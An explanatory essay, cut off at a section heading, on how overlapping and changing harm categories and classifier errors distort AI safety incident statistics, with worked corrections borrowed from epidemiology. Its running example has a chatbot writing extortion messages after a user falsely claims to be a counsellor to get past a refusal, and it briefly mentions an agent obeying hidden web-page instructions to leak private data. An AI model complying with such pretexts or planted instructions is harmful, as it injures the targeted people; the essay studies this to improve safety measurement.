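# How inconsistent harm categories in AI safety monitoring distort what developers learn from incidents

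## How a safety incident gets its label

AI safety monitoring tracks where and how often AI systems cause harm once people are using them. Companies that build chatbots and similar systems collect **safety telemetry**, meaning automatic records of how people use their models and how the models behave. Outside the companies, public databases collect **incidents**, which are events recorded as harm or near harm involving an AI system. The term is deliberately broad. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) rejects "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those words exclude intentional harm.

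Someone has to sort such events before anyone can count them. The class an event goes into is its **harm category**, or label. A **taxonomy** is a full list of categories with their definitions, and a **codebook** is the set of written rules for choosing which label to apply, whether a person or a model does the labeling. The resulting counts go into charts, which might show that harassment has fallen since the spring and scams have risen. Developers and regulators learn from these charts, which can mislead them even when every event is recorded and everyone has worked honestly. If the categories overlap, change, or differ between tools, a line on a chart can rise even when people's behavior hasn't changed.

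### One conversation and three true labels

In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he is a counsellor who runs workshops for victims of abuse and needs realistic examples of the messages abusers send. He is lying. He wants money from a former partner, and he supplies details about her so that the messages will fit her. The chatbot writes messages that call her selfish and worthless and suggest that a decent person would pay what she owes, and he sends them to her.

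The content of this incident is **toxicity**, which means text that is abusive, hateful or threatening in itself. The insults are meant to make her feel guilty enough to pay, so the mechanism is **manipulation**, which means influencing a person's beliefs or choices by deceptive or exploitative means. The man also lied about his job to get past a refusal, so his conduct is **policy evasion**, which means trying to obtain or produce what the rules forbid, whatever the content.

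One incident can carry all three labels, because each describes something different: what the text contains, how it influences the recipient, and how the user got it. Each label can also apply alone. A gentle message about an invented illness, sent to get the same money, is manipulation even though it contains no rude words. Insults thrown at a stranger over a lost game are toxic but don't manipulate anyone. A man who poses as a pharmacist to get a recipe for an illegal drug evades the rules without insulting anyone.

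Each label also suggests a different fix. A filter for abusive language would stop this batch of messages but let the gentle ones through. Training the model to recognise pressure for money would catch both. Giving less weight to job titles that nobody can check would help against both the false counsellor and the false pharmacist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes a similar point about causes. Suppose an AI agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. An analyst who blames the agent's software will clean up its inputs, while one who blames the page will block the site. Both are right, and a developer would want both answers, but a form with room for only one leaves out the other, and in the ex-partner case it leaves out two.

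### From a flag to a total

The conversation enters a developer's records only if a person or an automated system flags it. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, automated systems search for violations, and users or outsiders send in reports. Some of the automated systems are classifiers, models that score a piece of text for a particular kind of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of its Claude models. Several can run at once, each for a specific type of harm. The incidents a developer finds therefore depend a good deal on which classifiers it has built.

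OpenAI publishes the category list of one such model, which it offers free to other developers. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines 13 categories, and the model gives a separate yes or no for each, so a conversation can receive several labels. By the written definitions, the ex-partner messages plainly count as harassment, but they count as threatening harassment only if they mention violence or serious harm. The "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and a message that applies pressure is hardly instruction. The list has no category for manipulation or for the false job. The conversation is therefore labeled only as harassment.

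The model also detects some categories better than others. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well the scores separate true cases from the rest, with 1 as perfect. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure tends to fall when a category is rare in the test data, so the classifier's performance may not account for the whole gap. These figures are for a tool for outside developers, but according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company screens ChatGPT with an internal version of the same service.

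A flag does not prove that harm occurred. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag, so the conversation might have been flagged even if the chatbot had refused the man's request. Harm can also occur without a flag. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Cloud service incidents are very different from harassment, so the figure should not be applied here. If anything, the ex-partner is less able to report the incident than the people in that analysis were, because she has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages.

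Next, a reviewer applies the codebook. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation, its surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time, then decide whether it breaks the rules, needs escalation or can be dismissed. The same event may get a different label depending on how much the reviewer reads. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's output finds insults. If she reads from the start, she also finds the workshop story, and may believe it. If she looks through the account's history, she may find the man asking, a day later, how to answer a woman who refuses to pay.

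People or machines classify the incidents in public databases, working from press reports and similar documents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has two annotators independently classify each incident in the public AI Incident Database before a peer review, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a quicker method, in which a language model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause, then rates the severity in a separate step.

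Someone must then decide how many incidents to count. In June 2023, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,500 reports describing more than 540 distinct incidents, or between four and five reports per incident (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). Developers also merge records. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for account-level concerns, to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. If the man came back on four evenings and obtained eleven harmful messages, the developer could count eleven messages, four conversations, one account or one victim. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the field's open problems.

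Finally, the event is counted in a total, and people act on that total. Anthropic groups conversations into clusters to learn how common particular harms are. When its detection work flags a problem, its staff can change the reward models, which score a model's answers during training, or the system prompt, which gives standing instructions to a model in use. Hoffmann and Frase expect the analysis of harms to direct resources "to where prevention is needed most". There is weaker evidence that the totals affect staffing. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions metrics on users who break the rules and, in the same passage, a growing enforcement team. It doesn't state that the metrics determine the team's size, though they probably have some influence. If a developer's chart shows the ex-partner case as harassment, the chart gives the developer a reason to work on abusive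 language but not on false job titles.

### Three kinds of taxonomy

Most lists of AI harms sort by the harm done, by its cause, or by the rule that somebody broke.

CSET's framework classifies incidents by harm. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible (observable and verifiable, such as injury or lost money) and intangible (such as psychological harm or a violation of rights), and they separate harm that happened from harm that nearly did or reasonably could. An event counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced actual or potential harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. This link requires that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or behaved differently. A strict annotator might therefore exclude the case in the example, because the man could have written the insults himself. The definition can exclude many incidents. In the AI Incident Database's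 charts of CSET's work, only 59 of the 82 incidents in the information and communication sector meet it.

Counts of intangible harm are less reliable than counts of tangible harm, because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is unclear whether the fans or the referee suffered harm. If the ex-partner pays, two annotators will probably agree that she lost money, but they are less likely to agree about how the insults affected her.

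Other lists sort by cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, has a causal taxonomy that classifies risks by who caused the harm (a human or an AI system), whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It also has a domain taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the domain taxonomy as sorting risks by their effects, but the definitions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mix effects with causes. "Discrimination & Toxicity" refers to effects, while "Malicious Actors" refers to who caused the harm, so an incident in which a malicious actor produces something toxic could fit both.

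The third kind of list follows a company's rules. OpenAI lists harassment, illicit activity and attempts to circumvent safeguards as separate items in the rules it enforces. The table shows where the ex-partner conversation would fall under the published definitions.

| List | Sorts by | Place of the ex-partner conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Frase, as adapted for the AI Incident Database | Harm done | Detrimental content; also financial loss if she pays |
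| MIT AI Risk Initiative, domain taxonomy | Mostly effect | "Exposure to toxic content" or "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation"; at a stretch, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, causal taxonomy | Cause | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| OpenAI, moderation categories | Rule broken, judged by content | Harassment |
| OpenAI, usage rules | Rule broken | Harassment; circumventing safeguards |

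None of these placements is wrong. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, holds that reasonable parties will classify the same incident differently, which is why the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues agree that having several taxonomies can be useful, and they doubt that the categories in any single list can cover every incident without overlapping unless they are too coarse to be informative.

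A list with overlapping categories loses information when it allows only one choice. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records, works this way. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the models must select a single category within each taxonomy, and it leaves scoring the relevance of every category to future work. The ex-partner case would have to go under either toxic content or targeted manipulation. For severity, however, the tracker rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* warns that counts overlap across them. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, likewise let annotators list as many harms as they find. This records more about each incident,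 but the category counts no longer add up to the number of incidents, and a reader who adds them anyway will count the ex-partner case two or three times.

### Four faults

**Conflation** means filing different kinds of harm under one label. It differs from **misclassification**, which means assigning a case to the wrong category, because a coder can follow the codebook correctly and still conflate harms. MIT's definition of "Exposure to toxic content" covers hate speech, child sexual abuse material, pornography and profanity, so a rise in that category could reflect more child sexual abuse material or just more profanity.

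**Category drift** is a change over time in what a label covers or how people apply it, whether or not anyone announces the change. Suppose a developer changes its codebook in June so that insults meant to extract money count as manipulation instead of harassment. In July, recorded harassment falls and recorded manipulation rises, even though users behave as before. Drift can result from sensible updates. In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic commits to regularly updating its usage policy and classifiers in light of how people use its models. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of technologies from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but that continual revision breaks comparison over time.

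**Different tools also use different category lists.** OpenAI's usage rules include circumventing safeguards, but its public moderation model has no such category, so two counts of the same week's traffic could differ by every case of a user posing as a counsellor. The problem is worse across organisations, where Slattery and colleagues found the same word used for different problems and different words used for the same one. Category numbers can differ even within one organisation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* uses 4.3 for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, while the initiative's page of definitions uses it for cyberattacks and weapons. An analyst who matched the two by number would file the ex-partner case under weapons development.

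The last fault is counting in **different units**, such as messages, conversations, accounts, victims or news reports. One company may count eleven incidents where another counts one. Counts also depend on **exposure**, the amount of use or the number of people among whom the harm could occur. If a chatbot's traffic doubles, its harassment count may double too, even though no single conversation has become riskier.

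How much inconsistent labels matter depends on what one wants to learn from incident data. The public databases disagree about how many incidents there have been, yet Hoffmann and Frase found a steep upward trend in both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so because both databases rely on press reports. Labels matter more for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's finding that the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation showed a clear yearly rise from 2021 to 2025. The ex-partner case would raise that proportion if the model labeled it manipulation and lower it if the model labeled it toxic content. Under either label, developers could still see in the conversation log that a man got past a refusal by making up a job title.

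## What wrong and changing labels do to counts and trends

Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is by counting positive tests or diagnosis codes, some of which are wrong. Their theory of **outcome misclassification** describes how these errors affect the count. It applies almost unchanged to safety telemetry, with a classifier or reviewer in place of the test and a harm category in place of the disease.

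A classifier can be right about nearly every case and still produce a bad count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of a search for solar panels on 1,000 rooftops, 100 of which have them. The classifier is right about 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of the roofs without. It finds 98 of the 100 but also reports panels on 27 of the 900 bare roofs, for a total of 125, which is a quarter too high. Most of the error comes from the bare roofs because there are so many of them. Harmful conversations are far rarer than solar panels are in this example, so the problem is worse in safety work.

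### A rare harm and its false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a label works. **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of true cases that get the label. **Specificity** is the share of all other cases that correctly don't get it, so 1 − specificity is the false positive rate. The rate on a chart adds the true cases that the classifier caught to the false positives:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

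Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a month and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are toxic. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% catches 900 of the toxic conversations, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which adds 999 false positives. It therefore flags 1,899 conversations, a rate of 0.19%, and its **precision** (the share of flags that are right) is only 47%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) work through the same case in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how Pinterest measures harmful content, and they also find that the measured rate is 90% too high.

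The next month, either the harm or the classifier might change.

| | True rate | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Observed rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.1% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | |
| Toxicity doubles | 0.2% | 99.9% | 1,800 | 998 | 0.28% | +47% |
| Specificity slips | 0.1% | 99.8% | 900 | 1,998 | 0.29% | +53% |

The false rise is larger than the real one, and a developer who sees only the flags can't tell which has happened. More data won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The jump from 1,899 to 2,898 flags is already about 14 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so it would pass any ordinary significance test. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) list the belief that large samples make up for measurement error among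 five myths of their field.

A shift of a tenth of a percentage point is plausible. Dobi and colleagues tested several language models as labelers against a **gold set**, a sample that experts had carefully labeled to serve as the answer key. On one policy, the false positive rates of the best and worst set-ups differed by 7.2 percentage points. The gap in daily use should be much smaller, because the gold set probably held far more borderline material than ordinary traffic. But even one-seventieth of the measured gap would be enough to produce the false rise in the table.

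When the harm is rare, missed cases distort the count much less than false positives do. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the flags fall from 1,899 to 1,799, or about 5%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their labeling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabeled the same sample and experts have checked the most influential cases. They also defend the inflated figures on the grounds that false positives are rarely innocent posts. Experts usually find material close to the policy line, so the series still reflects unpleasant material that users saw. This offers some reassurance about the level but less about the trend, because a new prompt can change how much borderline material is flagged.

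When harms are more common, the error reverses. The example classifier's misses and false alarms balance when about 1% of conversations are toxic, and above that rate the chart undercounts them. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces exactly the right prevalence when a quarter of the population is ill, even though 30% of the people who test positive are healthy. So a correct total doesn't prove that the individual labels are correct, which matters to a developer who wants to train a model on them.

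### Working back to the true rate

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction. It takes two steps of algebra, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out in full. First, collect the terms of the formula that contain the true rate:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

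Then subtract the false positive rate from both sides and divide:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.1899%. Subtracting the 0.1% false positive rate leaves 0.0899%, and dividing that by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

Subtracting the false positive rate is unreliable when a harm is rare, because the observed rate and the false positive rate are nearly the same size and a small error in either can exceed the difference between them. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 99.8% would subtract 0.2% and get a negative rate, about −0.01%, while one who assumed no false positives would get 0.21%.

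In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a single false positive in a validation study greatly changes the corrected estimate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in a study in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. With no false positives in the validation study, the formula would give 5.7%, and with two it would give −1.0%.

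Gold sets for rare harms therefore need many harmless examples. To estimate the true rate in the chatbot example with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a developer would need about 124,000 harmless conversations in the gold set, even if specificity were the only source of uncertainty. Published evaluations of AI judges use much smaller sets. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It misjudged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs used to measure its specificity, so the correction turns any observed rate below 3.2% into zero. With 94 pairs, the smallest measurable nonzero false positive rate is about 1%, ten times the rate of the harm in the chatbot example. Bayesian versions of the correction can rule out negative rates from the start, but they can't make up for having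 too few harmless examples.

The formula also can't correct for missed defects when the judge reports none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less. The same paper calculates that an observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, but offers this only as a rough illustration. The sensitivity was based on a count of defect patterns and the observed rate on a count of conversation turns, so the two used different units.

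If the classifier is hardly better than chance, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this for language models that grade other models' answers.

Even a stable correction only brings the counts into line with the judgments of whoever wrote the answer key. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applies the formula separately to each label in a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, where a post can carry several labels. A model had marked 23.9% of posts as promotional and 23.3% as educational. The correction lowered these figures to 15.0% and 19.5%, which made educational posts more common than promotional ones. But the corrected educational figure would have been 12.7% with the first annotator's labels as the answer key and 24.0% with the second's. That 11.3-point gap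 is larger than the 3.8-point change the correction made to the educational figure.

### Two codebooks for the same incidents

When each incident can carry only one label, a case wrongly left out of one category is counted in another, so a single sensitivity and specificity no longer describe the errors. Analysts instead use a **confusion matrix**, a table that gives, for each true category, the share of its cases that receive each label. Most charts in effect show a plain tally of labels, which *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) calls "classify and count" and treats as the naive method that any serious alternative should beat.

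Suppose a developer has 600 incidents of toxicity, 300 of manipulation and 100 of policy evasion in each of two months. (To keep the sums simple, each incident has one true category, unlike the conversation about the ex-partner.) In the first month, reviewers using the old codebook file 40% of the manipulation and 50% of the evasion as toxicity, perhaps because the messages contain insults and the instructions mention insults first. They label everything else correctly, so recorded toxicity is 600 + 120 + 50 = 770. In the second month, a clearer codebook cuts both error rates to 10%, and recorded toxicity is 600 + 30 + 10 = 640.

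| Category | True count, both months | Old codebook | New codebook | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 600 | 770 | 640 | −17% |
| Manipulation | 300 | 180 | 270 | +50% |
| Policy evasion | 100 | 50 | 90 | +80% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Only the labels have changed, and they are now more accurate. A developer who thought the chart showed a change in the incidents themselves would credit the people working on abusive language and move some of them to manipulation and evasion. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from the total, which stays the same because the mislabeled cases only moved between categories.

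The same change of codebook can also hide a real improvement. If manipulation had fallen from 300 incidents to 200 between the months, the chart would have shown 180 for both, because the old codebook recorded 60% of the 300 and the new one would have recorded 90% of the 200.

An analyst who knows the confusion matrix can correct the counts, much as Rogan and Gladen did for one category. *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) gives the correction in matrix notation, multiplying the recorded figures by the inverse of the matrix, but here division is enough. The old codebook correctly recorded 60% of manipulation cases, so the true count is 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300. It correctly recorded half of evasion cases, so the true count is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. The 770 cases recorded as toxicity therefore include 120 of manipulation and 50 of evasion, which leaves 600 of toxicity. *Adjusted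 Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-category version of this method back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966, and credits Vucetic and Obradovic, in 2001, with first describing it as a quantification method, meaning a way to estimate how common each category is.

The correction requires the matrix for the codebook that produced the counts. Applying the old codebook's matrix to the new codebook's counts gives 370 cases of toxicity, 450 of manipulation and 180 of evasion, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. An outdated correction can therefore be worse than none. The developer needs a separate matrix for each codebook, which is one reason to label the same records under both codebooks (double coding).

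The more the old labels conflate two categories, the less reliably any matrix can correct the counts. If reviewers using the old codebook had labeled 95% of evasion cases as toxicity, the developer would have recorded about five cases of evasion. Each would have represented 20 cases, so one extra by chance would have raised the estimate by 20. If reviewers had labeled all evasion as toxicity, the matrix would have no inverse, and no calculation could recover the evasion count from the totals. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* lists several repairs for inversions that go wrong, such as clipping and rescaling the estimates. These produce plausible-looking estimates, but they can't restore a distinction that reviewers never recorded.

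### When the errors cancel

A count can be badly wrong and still give the right trend. If a classifier raises no false alarms and always misses the same share of cases, the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by a constant. For example, if it always misses half the cases, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 cases appears as a rise from 500 to 1,000, which is still a doubling.

White and Pagano (2010), in *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks*, proved a version of this for the reproductive number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects early in an outbreak. If health authorities record a constant share of cases, the usual estimate is the same as with complete data. A rising share makes the estimate too high, and a falling share makes it too low. White and Pagano applied this to an outbreak of H1N1 influenza in La Gloria, a village in Mexico. The raw data from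 the first 16 days gave a reproductive number of 1.41. Adding missed cases at a constant rate hardly changed it. When they assumed that the recorded share had climbed from 40% to 90%, the estimate fell to between 1.05 and 1.29, depending on how many villagers had caught the virus. At 1.05, an outbreak is barely growing. They assumed those shares rather than measuring them, but the shares aren't extreme for a period when people are just learning that there is something to report. A developer that has just started looking for a harm is probably in a similar position.

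False positives keep errors from cancelling out in a comparison, even when their rate is constant. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated how testing errors affect estimates of how well a vaccine works. When tests missed the same share of infections among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated but gave no false positives, the estimated odds ratio was typically only 1% to 3% too high. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive (a specificity of 99%), it was typically 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

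Goldstein and colleagues similarly note that a ratio between two groups tends to be unbiased when specificity is nearly perfect, whatever the sensitivity. How close to perfect it must be depends on how rare the harm is. In the chatbot example, a specificity of 99.9% still produced more false flags than correct ones and made a doubling look like a rise of 47%.

Labeling errors distort absolute differences less than percentage changes. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for AI-designed drugs, shows that if both samples have the same error rates, the false positive term cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other. This leaves the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. When toxicity doubles in the chatbot example, there are 1,000 more toxic conversations and 899 more flags. A developer who reports the extra flags per million conversations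 therefore understates the rise by about a tenth, while reporting the percentage change in flags understates it by more than half.

### Errors that vary with the month, the model or the user

Either kind of cancellation requires steady error rates. Epidemiologists call misclassification **non-differential** when sensitivity and specificity are the same across the groups being compared, and **differential** when either one varies. In safety data, the groups may be months, models or kinds of user. The drop in specificity and the change of codebook were both differential by month, so they produced false trends.

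*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) documents a case of errors that vary by user. The researchers ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labeled. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly called comments toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation between these errors and identity disclosure was weak, at 0.12, but it was enough to create a false finding. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, while the human labels showed no detectable relationship. Publishing the accuracy figure would not have revealed this problem. Of 48 earlier studies reviewed in the paper, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for the errors.

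A classifier's error rates can also vary by model. Suppose two chatbots each produce toxic text in 0.1% of conversations, but the second uses politer language, so the classifier catches only 60% of its toxic conversations instead of 90%. If the false positive rate is 0.1% for both, the first chatbot gets 1,899 flags per million conversations and the second gets 1,599. The second gets 16% fewer flags even though it produces toxic text just as often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one can reuse a Rogan–Gladen correction from one model to the next only by assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same. That assumption is most doubtful just after a developer has trained a model to avoid the language that the classifier recognizes.

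Public health officials face the same problem when they judge whether interventions work. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* points out that if authorities miss a growing share of infections, early measures may appear more effective than they are, and governments may delay stricter ones. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who championed hand-washing, used all deaths among new mothers as a stand-in for deaths from puerperal sepsis (childbed fever). Between two periods, the death rate fell by 8.0 percentage points. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* recalculates the change under different assumptions about how many of the deaths had other causes. The results range from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0, but they change markedly only when the share of wrongly included deaths differs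 between the periods. Semmelweis gave no evidence that it did, so his result probably stands. AI developers often do have evidence of such a change, such as a record of when a new classifier or codebook was introduced.

Goldstein and colleagues think it is safer to assume differential error unless there is good reason not to. Validation studies are usually too small to prove that two groups have equal error rates, and the rates can differ by chance alone. The same assumption seems right for safety telemetry, since developers keep changing both the models and the monitoring tools.

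### The belief that steady errors only weaken a difference

Many researchers believe that non-differential errors can hide a real difference but can't create or exaggerate one, and this belief is still used in current disputes. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ* replies to critics who worry about mismeasured fluoride that such errors usually weaken an association, so the true one "may in fact be stronger". By the same reasoning, a developer who sees a 47% rise in toxicity could conclude that the real rise is at least that large.

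The reasoning is sound for a single category and two periods with identical error rates. Adding the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction pulls it toward 1, and steady false positives add almost the same number to both counts. The ratio of 1,800 to 900 is 2, but adding about 1,000 false flags to each count lowers it to 1.47. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gets nearly the same figure, 1.46, for a true ratio of 2 with a more common event and a cruder test.

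With several categories, a recorded trend can be wrong even when reviewers make exactly the same kinds of mistake throughout. For example, if they use the old codebook in both months while toxicity falls from 600 incidents to 500 and manipulation doubles from 300 to 600, recorded toxicity rises by 3%, from 770 to 790, although the real figure fell by 17%. This happens because false toxicity labels come mostly from manipulation, so they increase when manipulation does. There were 170 in the first month and 290 in the second, of which 240 came from manipulation and 50 from other incidents. Van Smeden and colleagues make the related point that errors which are non-differential in detailed data can become differential once an analyst merges categories.

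The rule also describes averages, and a developer has only one set of data. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of a suspected cause that raised the risk of a disease by half. The records of who had been exposed to it were right 80% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy. On average the studies found an increase of only 28%, as the rule predicts, but 19% of them overestimated the true effect and 9% made the cause look protective. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected*, found that even a slight, non-differential error raised the estimate in 46% of simulated studies, usually by a little. Both papers deal with errors about the cause, which in telemetry would mean logging the wrong model version for a conversation, but chance affects errors about the outcome as well.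 Its effect is small with a million conversations a month, but in a public database with a few dozen incidents in a category, it could easily determine whether the trend appears to rise or fall.

Jurek and colleagues add that the rule holds only when error rates are exactly equal, and that small differences can cause substantial bias in the wrong direction. The slip in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% is one such difference. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found another exception in analyses with several variables, where even errors unrelated to anything else can exaggerate an effect.

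A weakened difference is a cautious result for someone trying to show that a harm has increased. But a developer about to release a model usually wants to show that any increase stays below some limit, and *Beyond survivorship bias* warns that misclassification makes such a test too easy to pass. Suppose the limit is 600 additional toxic conversations per million and the new model really adds 1,000. A classifier with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag only 499 more conversations per million, so the model would pass.

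## What health statistics show when codes and case definitions change

Countries classify diseases and causes of death using the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains and which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. When a country adopts a revision, its whole codebook changes on a known date, but the actual causes of death stay much the same from one day to the next. If a count jumps on that date, the jump is probably an **artifact**, a change in the figures caused by how cases are recorded. Statisticians call the date a **break in series** because the figures before and after it aren't directly comparable. Researchers have measured the size of the artifact for some of these breaks.

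### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States moved its death records from ICD-9 to ICD-10 at the start of 1999. The number of categories grew from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some of the rules for choosing between them changed. Those rules matter because doctors often list several conditions on a death certificate, but the statistics include only one **underlying cause** per person, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death.

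To find out what the new codebook did to the figures, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, went back to deaths from 1996. These already had ICD-9 codes, and the researchers coded them again under ICD-10. This is **double coding**. Their preliminary file held 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause they then worked out a **comparability ratio**:

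comparability ratio = deaths with this cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths with this cause under ICD-9

Both counts come from the same death certificates, so a change in the nation's health can't affect the ratio between them. For example, septicemia (blood poisoning) accounted for 17,791 of the deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.19.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
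|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts |
| Septicemia | 1.19 | Now takes precedence over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Stroke and related diseases | 1.06 | Now take precedence over pneumonia |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Gains and losses nearly cancel |
| Falls | 0.84 | An unexplained fracture no longer counts as a fall |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Pneumonia more often counts as a consequence of something else |

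Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose under ICD-10 because ICD-9 had required a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the death was counted separately as presenile dementia. ICD-10 dropped that requirement, and about 95% of the extra Alzheimer's deaths came from the presenile dementia category. Alzheimer's was not among the top ten causes of death for 1996 on the old list, but was eighth on the new list for the same year.

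ICD-10 attributes fewer deaths to pneumonia because one coding rule changed. People who are already very ill often die of pneumonia, and under both revisions coders choose the earlier illness as the cause of death if the pneumonia is obviously a consequence of it. ICD-10 applies this rule to many more illnesses, so someone who has a stroke, catches pneumonia in the hospital and dies is now more likely to be counted as a stroke death. The number of deaths attributed to influenza hardly changed, with a ratio of 1.01. The deaths no longer attributed to pneumonia were spread over heart disease, stroke, cancer and several other causes, most of them so large that the additions barely changed their totals.

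Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. To adjust for the change in cause-of-death coding between those years, Anderson and colleagues multiplied the 1998 figure by 0.6982, which gives 64,144 and reduces the drop to 0.7%. Without that adjustment, a vaccination campaign started in 1998 could have appeared to save about 28,000 lives.

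### Where a comparability ratio goes wrong

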